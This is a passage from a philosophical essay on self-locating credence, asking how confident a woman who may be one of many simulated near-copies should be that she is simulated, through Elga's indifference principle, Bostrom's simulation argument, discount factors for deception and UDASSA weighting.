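3. A trivial change to a candidate should make at most a small difference to Ada's credence that she is that candidate.
4. So Ada's credence that she is the near-copy should be close to 1/2.

Premise 1 follows from the indifference principle. Premise 2 seems safe, since the historian could change one number in a file. Premise 3 is the controversial one.

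Elga uses a similar step in defending the indifference principle. Experimenters wake a man called Al and his duplicate, and five minutes later they put one of them, chosen by a coin toss, into a coma. Elga argues that whoever stays awake should have the same credence about the coin whether the delay is five minutes, thirty seconds or zero. This is plausible because the length of the delay is not evidence about the coin. The colour of the dog, however, might be evidence about who Ada is.

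Premise 3 also has to allow each trivial change to make a small difference to Ada's credence. If trivial changes made no difference, enough of them would turn the simulated woman into Napoleon and still leave Ada with a credence of 1/2 that she was him. If each change can lower her credence by up to 0.001, 500 changes can take it from 1/2 to zero. So even if the argument works, it shows only that credence should decline gradually, not how quickly.

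The main reply is that a small difference in evidence can justify a large difference in belief. Suppose two hotel guests wake up in identical rooms, 417 and 418. If one of them finds a key marked 417, she can be nearly certain that she isn't in 418, even though a one-digit difference between keys hardly affects her life. If Ada clearly remembers a brown dog and knows that the simulated woman remembers a black one, premise 3 is false for the same reason. In reply to another continuity argument, Adlam makes the related point that being certain in one case doesn't oblige you to be nearly certain in a neighbouring one.

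Limiting premise 3 to differences that Ada can't detect may not save it, because two people's evidence may differ even when neither can tell. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, a man is bald if he has fewer than a certain number of hairs, but nobody can find out what that number is. Likewise, there may be an exact shade at which the simulated woman's memory stops being the same evidence as Ada's. Ada's evidence would then rule out her being that woman, even though Ada couldn't tell that it did.

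This is a coherent position, but it doesn't give Ada much practical help. If she is 80% confident that the woman's memory is on the near side of the edge, it seems reasonable for her credence that she is that woman to be 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. The darker the dog, the less confident she would be, so her credence would still decline gradually. If her credence should instead depend on the evidence she has rather than the evidence she thinks she has, she would have no way of knowing what it should be.

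### Whether a simulated person can think the same thought

A different objection is that the real and simulated Adas don't share the relevant thoughts. Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat couldn't truly think that it was a brain in a vat, because its words would have no connection to real brains and vats. Schneider and Olum (2013) consider the same argument about simulations in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*. When a simulated Ada says "I am a simulation", the word "simulation" refers to the sort of program that people run inside her world. She isn't one of those, so her statement is false, as it is when the real Ada says it. Anyone who wonders whether she is a simulation can therefore apparently conclude that she isn't.

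Schneider and Olum give two replies. The first accepts that the two women have different thoughts, but the difference comes entirely from outside them and neither has access to it, so they still can't tell their situations apart. This reply works if being indistinguishable is enough to make someone a candidate, but not if a candidate must have exactly your evidence and your evidence includes what your thoughts are about. The real Ada's evidence would then include facts about her real brother, and a simulated Ada's would include facts about a simulated one.

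Their other reply is that "simulation" isn't tied to a particular kind of stuff, as "brain" may be. Computation is a mathematical idea, so people inside and outside a simulation can mean the same thing by it. They add that if someone copies a living person's brain into a computer, the copy's words presumably keep their old meanings, at least at first. This last point doesn't apply to a simulated Ada, who has never lived outside the program, but the point about computation seems enough to let her ask whether she is simulated, even if she and the real Ada mean different people by "my brother".

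### How many copies there are

Ada also needs to know how many candidates there are. Schneider and Olum suppose that someone copies your brain into a computer while you sleep. If there is one simulation, the odds that you wake up as a simulation are 1:1, and if there are 100, the odds are 100:1. This assumes that identical simulations count separately. But some computers do every calculation twice for reliability. If a simulation on one of those counted as two people, your credence would depend on how an engineer had chosen to prevent errors, which would be strange.

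If identical simulations count as one person instead, you have to decide how much they must differ to count as separate people. Schneider and Olum can't find a cutoff that isn't arbitrary, since two simulations might differ by a single atom. They also describe a ten-horse race in which each of ten groups of 100 identical simulations bets on a different horse. After the race, the program makes a tiny, unnoticed change to each of the 100 winners. The winners are now 100 different people, while each losing group still counts as one, so there are 100 winners and 9 losers. Each person's credence that she has won should then jump from 1/10 to 100/109, even if she hasn't heard the result.

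Schneider and Olum therefore count duplicates separately, but they see no clear criterion for where to stop. A second computer that merely copies each state of the first might count as another person, and so might a tape that stores the states. They find this deeply troubling for the whole method of reasoning as though you were a typical observer.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, also argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they shared a single experience, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so on that view nobody could cause new pain.

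Bostrom's account also applies to duplicated hardware. Suppose a computer made of copper wires is running a mind, and a layer of insulation is inserted to split every wire and component lengthways before the two halves are moved apart. Bostrom argues that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the other half. Afterwards, each half would carry on independently. So on his account, a machine that does every operation twice but combines the results before the next one contains one mind, while two separate computers contain two, even if they always do the same thing.

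Other cases fall in between, such as insulation that leaks at random. Bostrom finds it implausible that a whole extra mind would appear at some exact level of leakage, and concludes that the number of minds can be a fraction. A computer with unreliable parts might support 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same to the person having it, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two people suffer identically.

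Not everyone values copies in this way. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that our world is one of 100 perfectly synchronised simulations whose owners are running out of money. They can either shut down 99 of them or gamble on a 1% chance of saving all 100, with a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, but Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much value. One commenter replied that the choice would feel less obvious if somebody else were running another 50 copies that were sure to survive. You could share Dai's preference and still think that there are 100 minds, because the preference is about what matters. It doesn't determine what credence you should have that you are in a particular simulation.

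In a footnote to a 2026 paper, Neal asks: if two identical programs in identical environments make only one conscious being, would a barely perceptible difference in some colours make two? Neal leaves this open, and also asks whether the answer matters for anything. For Bostrom, the difference in colours doesn't change the number of minds, because two independent computers already contain two even when their programs and environments are identical.

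Full non-indexical conditioning gives a less abrupt answer, at least about credence. Suppose a woman knows that she is simulated, but not whether the historian made one run or two from the same seed. Each run paints her kitchen at random in one of k shades she can tell apart, and is otherwise identical. The probability that somebody sees exactly her shade is 1/k if there is one run, and 1 − (1 − 1/k)² if there are two. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 2 − 1/k. With one possible shade, the ratio is 1, so the extra run makes no difference to her credence. With two shades it is 1.5, and with 100 it is 1.99, almost as if the second run contained a completely different person.

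The historian's 1,000 Adas are easier to count than these duplicates because they come from different seeds and differ in many ways they can notice. Bostrom would count the Adas as 1,000 people, as would Schneider and Olum, and even someone who counts identical minds as one would do the same.

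## How to divide belief among the candidates

Suppose a woman who has just opened the brother's letter accepts that she could be the real Ada or one of several simulated ones. How confident should she be that she is simulated? Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for exact copies, and the popular answer is to give each candidate equal credence, as the indifference principle requires. Both the principle and the best-known argument for it are controversial, although equal credence can seem too obvious to need an argument.

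### Elga's thought experiments

Elga first uses the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car, to argue that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but this doesn't help him tell the time because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil's memories don't help him tell that he isn't the duplicate.

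To show that the two possibilities deserve exactly equal credence, Elga considers Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al however it lands. Al and his duplicate then wake in states that neither can tell apart. Al knows all this in advance, so when he wakes he could be at any of four centres: heads and Al (HA), heads and the duplicate (HD), tails and Al (TA), or tails and the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about his credences:

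1. P(heads) = 0.1, because waking up tells him nothing about the coin.
2. P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1, because the coin has no bearing on who he is.
3. P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1.

TA is nine times as probable as HA by claim 2, and so is TD by claim 3. TA and TD are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a probability of 0.9, each gets 0.45. HA gets a ninth of that, 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is 0.05 + 0.45 = 1/2. The coin doesn't affect the duplication, so the answer should be the same without it.

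Elga defends claim 3, the controversial one, by changing the experiment so that only one person wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Al's credence in heads was 0.1 the night before. Elga argues that it should still be 0.1 on waking, because Al already knew that somebody would wake in exactly this state however the coin landed.

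The man who wakes should not conclude that the coin landed heads just because he remembers being Al, since the duplicate would draw the same conclusion after tails. Al could work out in advance that whoever woke would reason this way and be relieved to have survived, and that there was a 90% chance that this person would be wrong.

Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to centres in different worlds, because you would then have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat in some merely possible world as to being who you think you are. Even when restricted to centres in the same world, the principle has a consequence that makes Elga uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and will suffer torture if they surrender. He should then think he is probably one of those brains, so he shouldn't surrender.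 His enemies could respond with thousands of brains that will suffer torture if they don't surrender, and he could respond with millions.

### Objections to the coma step

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's defence of claim 3 is circular. Let a be the credence that Al would have in being Al if both men had woken. By Bayes' theorem,

P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

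This is 0.1, as Elga claims, only when a is 1/2, which is what he set out to prove. If a is 0.9, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 1/2. A man who is fairly sure that he is Al should become more confident of heads when he learns that Al woke only after heads.

Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is reasonable when Al has no reason to favour either possibility, but they deny that Elga has derived it. Elga replied by email that the argument could treat claim 3 as an undefended premise, provided it is plausible independently of the indifference principle. They agreed that this would avoid the circularity but don't find the premise independently plausible.

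The claim that whoever wakes in the coma experiment should still give heads a 10% chance seems to have some plausibility of its own, because you can think about the coin without first deciding who you are. Someone who thinks Al should be 90% sure that he is Al has to accept a coherent but surprising conclusion: whoever wakes should think heads as likely as tails, although the coin had only a 10% chance of landing heads.

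Weatherson objects to giving Al any precise credence. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Nobody has that sort of reason to assign a definite probability to a war breaking out, or to copper reaching a certain price in twenty years. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the question about copper, so Al's credence should be a range, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8. Al can still treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range.

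On this view, the coin's probability can become vague too. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence that it landed on 2 becomes as vague as her credence that horse 2 won. Similarly, in the coma experiment, the coin landed heads if and only if the man who woke is Al. If his credence about who he is should be vague, so should his credence about the coin.

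Weatherson also points out that Al will notice particular things when he wakes, such as a pain or a stray thought about money, and that he doesn't know whether these are equally likely for him and the duplicate. This worry seems minor if the duplicate is perfect, but it is more serious for a near-copy, because an imperfect model may produce some thoughts much more or less often than the original does.

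### Builes's defence

Builes's *Center Indifference and Skepticism* defends a version of the principle that applies to any two centres in the same world that are compatible with your evidence. If you learn that you are at one of the two, your credence in each should be 1/2. Someone who thinks your evidence includes the fact that you have hands can accept this version, because it refers to evidence instead of experience. They would say that your evidence rules out being a brain in a vat, so the principle doesn't apply to that case.

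One of Builes's two main reasons for equal credence is that any other division seems arbitrary. Scientists often prefer simpler theories, but that preference doesn't help here, because the theory of the world is the same whichever person you are. Even if one of the two positions is somehow simpler, somebody occupies it either way.

The other reason to divide belief equally is that an unequal division can make duplicates disagree even though they have the same evidence. Suppose somebody is about to torture either you or your duplicate, and you are confident that it won't be you. Your duplicate reasons in the same way, so he is equally confident that it won't be him. You therefore disagree about who will suffer, though neither of you has made a mistake that the other could point out. If each of you has a credence of 1/2 that he will be the victim, you agree.

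A range of credences would also avoid this disagreement, but Builes asks why the range should be, say, 0.317 to 0.753 rather than any other. The least arbitrary range seems to be the whole interval from 0 to 1. But on the usual interpretation, you would then not count as more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in a particular room of the two.

Weatherson's cases with infinitely many duplicates are harder for the principle. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and numbers them, Morgan has to give zero credence to having any particular number, yet she is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities. Builes is willing to give up that rule, but also offers a version of the principle that applies only to worlds with finitely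 many candidates.

The restricted version may not be enough. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him and makes two duplicates, then rolls again to decide whether to torture both or make two duplicates of each, and so on. He ends up torturing the only Odysseus, or two out of three, or four out of seven, so in every finite case more than half of them are tortured. Yet each Odysseus faces a die with only a 1/6 chance of landing on 6. This conflict doesn't require a world with infinitely many people, but it does require that there be no limit on how many there might be. Ada, at least, can ignore it, because the historian made exactly 1,000 runs.

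How Ada should divide her credence may depend on whether presentism, the view that only the present exists, is true. Builes takes a "world" to be everything that exists, so if presentism is true, people who live at different times are never in the same world, and the principle doesn't apply between them. The historian runs his program long after the real Ada's lifetime, so a presentist Ada could accept the principle and still favour being the real one. It seems odd that the timing could matter so much, since she would have to divide her credence equally if the program were running next door as she read the letter. But someone who thinks that past, present and future people all exist, as Builes's opponents of presentism do, can't avoid equal division this way.

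### The simulation argument

The best-known use of an indifference principle is the simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilisations that become able to simulate their ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to reach this stage. Let f_I be the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

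f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for a civilisation's real history. Suppose only 1% of civilisations reach the advanced stage and only 1% of those are interested in running simulations, but each of these runs a million. Then f_P × f_I × N_I is 100, and about 99% of people like us are simulated.

Bostrom thinks N_I would be extremely large. He estimates that simulating all the minds in human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² per second. So unless f_P or f_I is very close to zero, f_sim is very close to one. This means that either almost no civilisations like ours reach the advanced stage, or almost no advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, or almost everyone like us is simulated, but the formula doesn't settle which.

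You use a principle of indifference when you apply the third possibility to yourself. Bostrom's principle is that if a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are more typical of simulated people or real ones, your credence that you are simulated should be x. The simulated people need not match you exactly. Bostrom compares being simulated to having a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people have it and you haven't taken a test, your credence that you have it should be 30%, even though the people who have it differ from you in many ways.

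So Bostrom's principle, unlike Elga's, covers near-copies. But it applies only if you have no relevant information, and that condition matters here. *Are You a Sim?* argues that if you have specific information about whether you are in a group, you should base your credence on that information rather than on the proportion of people in the group. If the historian's program produced hardly any women who remember a farm, Ada's memory of one would be such information.

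The number of simulations you know about can also be a poor guide to whether you are in one. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives a different argument that we are probably simulated, but denies that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, must make this more likely. One reason for caution is that we are not among the people in any simulation we run, since it is inside our own world. Such simulations can be evidence about what other civilisations do, but they don't add to the list of people we might be.

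### A bias against being deceived

If the indifference principle gives you reason to believe that you are simulated, it might also give you reason to believe that you are hallucinating. Some theories in cosmology predict enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations and last only a moment. If the Boltzmann brains that happen to have your experiences greatly outnumber the ordinary people who do, the principle implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explain that a believer in indifference has to either reject the cosmology or accept that she is probably hallucinating.

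They distinguish two versions of indifference. The weak version, like Elga's principle, covers only centres with the same evidence. The strong version gives every centre in a world the same starting probability, before you take any evidence into account, including evidence about who you are. The difference matters for near-copies. Suppose that in one possible world only the real Ada remembers a brown dog, and in another only a simulated Ada does. Neither world contains two people with the same evidence, so the weak version allows a woman who remembers a brown dog to favour being real as strongly as she likes. The strong version doesn't allow this if she also has a rule for weighing the worlds, such as thirding.

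Dogramaci and colleagues then explore a rival to both versions, in which a deceived centre gets a lower starting probability than an undeceived one in the same world. They represent this bias by a discount factor, so that a factor of 0.1 gives each deceived centre a tenth of the probability of each undeceived one. The bias could let you accept that many people with your experiences are hallucinating without concluding that you probably are. It also fits some familiar replies to scepticism. Perhaps you are entitled to trust your senses because you couldn't investigate anything otherwise. That would give you a reason to think that you aren't deceived, but not that other people aren't.

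A fixed discount helps only if there aren't too many deceived people. With a factor of 0.1, your odds of being deceived are 1 to 1 if there are 10 deceived duplicates, and 100 to 1 if there are 1,000. The numbers in the cosmological case are so large that the factor would have to be extremely small to offset them, and it is hard to see what could justify one that small.

The bias can also move your credence about a fair coin away from 1/2. Suppose there is one person on Monday, who correctly believes her room is green. She dies that night, and somebody tosses a fair coin. After heads, the only person on Tuesday is in a white room under green light, so she wrongly believes it is green. After tails, the only person on Tuesday is in a room that really is green. Given that it is Monday, your credence that the coin will land heads should surely be 1/2, because nobody has tossed it yet. If the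 factor is 0.1, Monday-heads, Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails get equal probability, and Tuesday-heads gets a tenth as much. Heads therefore gets 1.1/3.1 in total, or about 35%.

You could instead insist that heads and tails each start with a probability of 1/2. Of the heads half, 10/11 goes to Monday and 1/11 to the deceived woman on Tuesday, while the tails half is split equally between the two days. If you then learn that it is Monday, your credence in heads rises to 20/31, or about 65%. Either way, you seem to be disregarding what you know about a fair coin.

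Dogramaci and colleagues describe a way to keep the bias from conflicting with chance in this case. Before you take into account that you exist, you can give some probability to not existing at all, and give more of it to the heads world because one of its two people is deceived. Heads and tails can then start at 1/2 each, and your credence in heads given Monday is also 1/2. As in thirding, your existence favours the tails world, so this approach commits you to the idea that your own existence can be evidence about a coin.

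Another problem is that discounting cases in which you are deceived lets you become more confident that a scene is as it appears just by deciding to look at it. Suppose you know that you will see a red wall when you open your eyes, and you give a 1% probability to the redness being a trick of the light. Before you open your eyes, you aren't deceived in either case. Once you open them, you are deceived if it is a trick. With a discount factor of 0.1, your credence that it is a trick then falls to about 0.1%, even though you saw exactly what you expected.

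Dogramaci and colleagues couldn't find a good definition of deception to support the reply that people under trick lighting aren't deceived in the relevant sense. If being deceived means that the rational beliefs for your evidence are mostly false, the definition is circular, because the theory is supposed to determine which beliefs are rational. The simulated Adas are hard to classify for the same reason. Each may have false memories of a childhood, but she knows about the project and may reasonably suspect that the memories are false. Without a clearer account of deception, Ada can't tell whether the bias should affect her at all.

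### Whether any division is required

Adlam denies that there is a right way to divide credence among exact copies, and allows any division that obeys the laws of probability. This would leave the simulation argument with little force for exact copies, because you could accept that most people with your evidence are simulated and still be confident that you are not.

Bostrom points out that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins. Adlam replies that this matters only if you care equally about everyone's winnings. Suppose experimenters make five copies of you and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies in comas for a year and feed each in proportion to her number. When each copy wakes, she bets on her number before she can find out her weight. If every copy's winnings count equally, they should all bet on 1, because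 two of the five will win. If the winnings of heavier copies count for more, it may be better for them all to bet on 10. Adlam concludes that in such cases a credence just expresses how much you care about each copy.

This is a good reply to Bostrom's betting argument, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for equal credence. A copy who isn't betting might still wonder what number she will see when the experimenters hand her a card. What she should expect to see doesn't seem to depend on how much she cares about the heavy copy.

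Adlam's other main argument starts with a standard problem for indifference. When you roll a die, you could list the outcomes as "1" and "not 1", but you shouldn't give each a probability of 1/2. The way a fair die falls justifies treating the six faces as equally likely, and a loaded die would justify different probabilities. But no physical process drops you into one copy and not another. So nothing shows that you should count each conscious person as one outcome instead of, for example, each kilogram of person.

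Builes and Adlam agree that nothing could favour one exact copy over another. Builes concludes that you should therefore divide your credence equally among the copies, while Adlam concludes that you may divide it however you like. Adlam is right that equal division doesn't have the kind of support that physics gives to probabilities for dice. But if Ada divided her credence by weight, and two exactly alike simulations of her ran on computers of different weights, she would think she was more likely to be the one on the heavier computer. This breaks no law of probability, but it is hard to think of any other reason to believe it.

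Adlam also replies to Elga's coma experiment. Only one person wakes in it, so his uncertainty is about the world, specifically how the coin landed, and Adlam accepts that his credence in heads should be 0.1. In the original experiment two people wake, so part of the uncertainty is purely self-locating, and Adlam denies that the answer to the coma case fixes the conditional credence in the original one. Azhar and colleagues accept the link between the two cases but deny that the answer to the coma case has to be 0.1. Someone who rejects Elga's conclusion therefore has to give up the natural view about the coin, the usual rule that a conditional credence is what you should believe on learning the condition, or, like Weatherson, precise credences.

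Very lopsided cases are the hardest for Adlam. Suppose 1,000 exact copies wake, all with blue hair. Each can be certain that her hair is blue. Now suppose that one of them has green hair instead. Adlam's view allows every copy to be 99% confident that she is the one with green hair, although 999 of them will be wrong. Adlam answers a similar case by saying that certainty in the first version rests on a fact about the world, that nobody with these experiences has green hair, which is no longer true in the second. But that doesn't make it any easier to believe that a copy who hasn't yet seen her hair could reasonably expect it to be green.

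### Ada's credence

The disagreement between these views may matter less for Ada than how closely the simulated Adas have to match her. Suppose someone she trusts completely tells her that the real Ada has exactly her evidence. Suppose too that each of the 1,000 simulated Adas independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having exactly that evidence. The expected number of simulated Adas who match is then 0.1.

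With thirding, her credence that she is simulated is the expected number of simulated matches divided by the expected number of all matches, including the real Ada:

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 1/11, or about 9.1%

Halving instead divides each world's prior probability equally among its matching women. There is about a 90.5% probability that no simulated woman matches, in which case she is the real Ada. The probability that one simulated woman matches is about 9.05%, and half of that goes to being simulated. The probability that two match is about 0.45%, and two thirds of that goes to being simulated. Adding these shares and the tiny ones from larger numbers of matches gives a probability of about 4.8% that she is simulated.

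If Adlam is right, Ada has more freedom in setting her credence that she is simulated. There is a 9.5% chance that at least one simulated woman matches her. If she keeps that probability fixed, as halving does, her credence can be anything from zero to 9.5%. If she instead combines thirding with a tenfold discount for being deceived, and counts the simulated women as deceived, her credence is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%.

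All these figures are based on exact matches. Suppose instead that Ada's evidence includes only what is on her mind as she reads: she is a schoolteacher, her brother wants money, and it is a cold morning. Perhaps 1 simulated woman in 10 has that evidence. Then there are about 100 matches, and thirding gives a credence of 100/101, or about 99%.

| Chance that a simulated woman matches | Expected matches | Thirding | Halving | Thirding with a tenfold discount |
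|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 36.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 90.9% |

The historian's program and the number of runs are the same in every row, so Ada's credence depends on how finely she describes her evidence as well as on how many simulations there are. With thirding, if there are N runs and each has a probability m of matching, her credence is Nm/(1 + Nm). Describing her evidence so loosely that ten times as many women match has the same effect as running the program ten times as often.

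The first row, which uses the most detailed description, assumes she knows that the real Ada matches her in every detail. If she knows only that the real Ada fits the loose description, she can use that description without ignoring any of her evidence, provided the model produces the remaining details as often as it should. Those details then cancel out, as the farm did under full non-indexical conditioning, and with thirding her credence should be about 99%. If she later learns that the real Ada shares every one of her memories, it should fall to about 9%.

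## Weighting worlds by how simply they can be described

Ada can't count the women who match her until she decides how finely to describe her evidence. Counting also fails if the universe contains infinitely many matches. She could instead weight candidates by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies them, giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

### Programs and their weights

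A computer stores a program as a string of bits (0s and 1s), and the program's length is the number of bits. A short program can print a million zeros, because it needs little more than an instruction to print zeros and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. But if you toss a coin 1,000 times and write down the results, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than 1,000 bits that prints them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

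Now suppose you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. You have a 1/8 chance of writing any particular 3-bit program and a 1/16 chance of writing any particular 4-bit program, so each extra bit halves the chance. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that a program written in this way prints x:

m(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p that print x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each program has to mark its own end, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. If three programs print x, with lengths of 100, 101 and 103 bits, then m(x) is 1.625 × 2^(−100). The shortest program contributes most of the total, and in general m(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law* (2017), compares this to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are easier to reach than others.

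No program can calculate m(x) exactly for every x. A program that has run for a year without printing anything might print x tomorrow, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will finish. You can estimate m(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate will never be too high, but you can't tell how far it is below the true value.

### UDASSA

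According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer engineer Wei Dai first suggested using these weights to reason about who you are. He did so on a mailing list about the idea that every possible universe exists. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, stated the view compactly. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution", another term for algorithmic probability, and "absolute self-selection assumption", which is the assumption that you should think of your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. In UDASSA, moments with a higher algorithmic probability are more likely to be drawn.

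A program could specify Ada's present experience by listing all her memories and perceptions, but the list would be very long. Finney suspects that most of the weight of people like us comes from programs with two parts, one that computes a universe from simple laws and one that finds the observer in it. The two parts together may be much shorter than the list.

This approach can handle infinitely many copies, as in Weatherson's example, where the copies are numbered and Morgan is one of them. UDASSA lets her give some credence to being each copy, because a copy's weight shrinks as its number takes longer to write, and the weights have a finite total. But she must then think she is more likely to be copy 3 than copy 48,213,907, although both have the same evidence. The indifference principle forbids this, and it is hard to see why a copy's number should matter to her.

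Finney admits that the view also seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3, and suggests considering only things similar to us in nature and complexity. This restriction is sensible, but it brings back part of the problem of deciding what you might be.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that a program needs L bits to compute Ada's world and find her in it, so its weight is 2^(−L). A different program produces a woman with exactly the same experience by running the historian's simulation. It would also need L bits if the historian hadn't had to correct the simulation by hand, perhaps because it kept putting the port on the wrong side of the river. If the corrections take 20 bits, this program's weight is 2^20, or 1,048,576, times smaller. If no other programs matter, Ada should be about a million times more confident that she is the original than that she is in the corrected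 simulation.

Now suppose the simulation needs no corrections, but the historian runs it 1,000 times and gets the same woman each time. A program that picks out one of these women has to specify the run, which takes about 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024. If the rest of the program takes L bits, each simulated woman has 1/1,024 of the original's weight.

| | Number | Extra bits for each | Combined weight (original = 1) |
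|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected simulation | 1 | 20 | 0.00000095 |
| Uncorrected runs | 1,000 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Runs that share the same corrections | 1,000 | 30 | 0.00000093 |

With 1,000 uncorrected runs, Ada's credence that she is simulated is 0.98/1.98, or about 49%. Thirding would give 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The number of runs hardly affects the first figure because specifying a particular run takes more bits when there are more of them.

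Finney nevertheless says that copies count, and *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* argues that many copies of a brain make its thoughts easier to specify. They are right if extra copies don't make the directions longer. Suppose the historian's computer is a landmark that takes 10 fewer bits to find than the real Ada. Each run then has the same weight as she does, and the odds that Ada is simulated are 1,000 to 1, the same as with thirding. Nobody knows how many bits either set of directions would take. The 20 bits are uncertain too, since a program that computed the historian's whole world would produce his corrections without listing them.

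The lengths also depend on which computer the programs are written for. On a machine with a one-bit code for the historian's corrections, the odds against the corrected simulation would be two to one instead of a million to one. Defenders of UDASSA point out that any universal computer, meaning one that can run every possible program, can imitate any other. If the imitation takes c extra bits, switching machines changes the weight of any string by a factor of at most 2^c. But a 20-bit imitation program could cancel the million-to-one odds. No reasonable choice of machine is likely to reverse a difference of a billion bits.

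The approach also gives zero probability to devices that could tell which programs finish, and Finney (2005) notes in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that we may not be certain such devices are impossible. Dai (2007) worried in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that an AI built to reason this way could never accept that something non-computable existed, whatever evidence it saw. By then Dai considered the view flawed but a useful stepping stone.

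UDASSA also doesn't determine what you should expect to happen to you. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. UDASSA can assign a weight to each of the three people who will then exist, but it has no rule for which of them you will become. It therefore doesn't settle whether your chance of remaining the original is 1/2 or 1/3.

### Algorithmic idealism

Müller (2025) treats this question about the future as the basic one in *Algorithmic idealism*. He imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says this isn't a real question, because all there is to know is that there is a person now and there will be a computer running a simulation later.

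Müller agrees that physics doesn't answer the patient's question, but thinks there must be an answer. Nobody but the patient could check it. If you asked the simulated patient whether she had woken up, she would say yes even if the original had died and someone with her memories had replaced her. In a talk also titled *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2026) calls this a private experiment, as opposed to a public one, whose result everybody can observe.

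The theory has two postulates:

1. There is a set of self states, the patterns that one can be at a given moment. Everything there is to say about an agent at that moment, including what follows about her past and future, depends only on her self state.
2. If you are in one self state now, you will be in another next, and which one is a matter of chance. The chances are objective, and they are the ones that a universal method of induction would assign if it were given your present state.

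Induction here means predicting the future by extending past patterns, and a universal method of induction works in a very wide range of possible environments. A person's self state might be the pattern of connections in her brain. It doesn't include where she is, or even that there is a world around her.

The chances are supposed to be a law of nature, not a description of anybody's beliefs. An insect walking off the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall even if it is not intelligent enough to expect one.

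Müller has worked out one preliminary version in detail, the bit model. A self state is a finite string of bits, and at each step a 0 or a 1 is added to the end. Solomonoff induction gives the chance of each, using algorithmic probability to predict the next bit from the bits so far. After n ones in a row, for example, the chance of a zero is roughly 1/n for most values of n. If a computable process produces the bits, these predictions almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. So if the laws of physics are computable, the bit model will agree with them in the long run.

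This still doesn't explain why there appear to be laws of physics at all. Let μ be any computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences of experiences, and let K(μ) be the number of bits needed to specify it. Müller proves that your experiences have a chance of at least 2^(−K(μ)) of coming to follow μ in the long run. For a 10-bit rule, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, and for a 20-bit rule, it is at least about one in a million.

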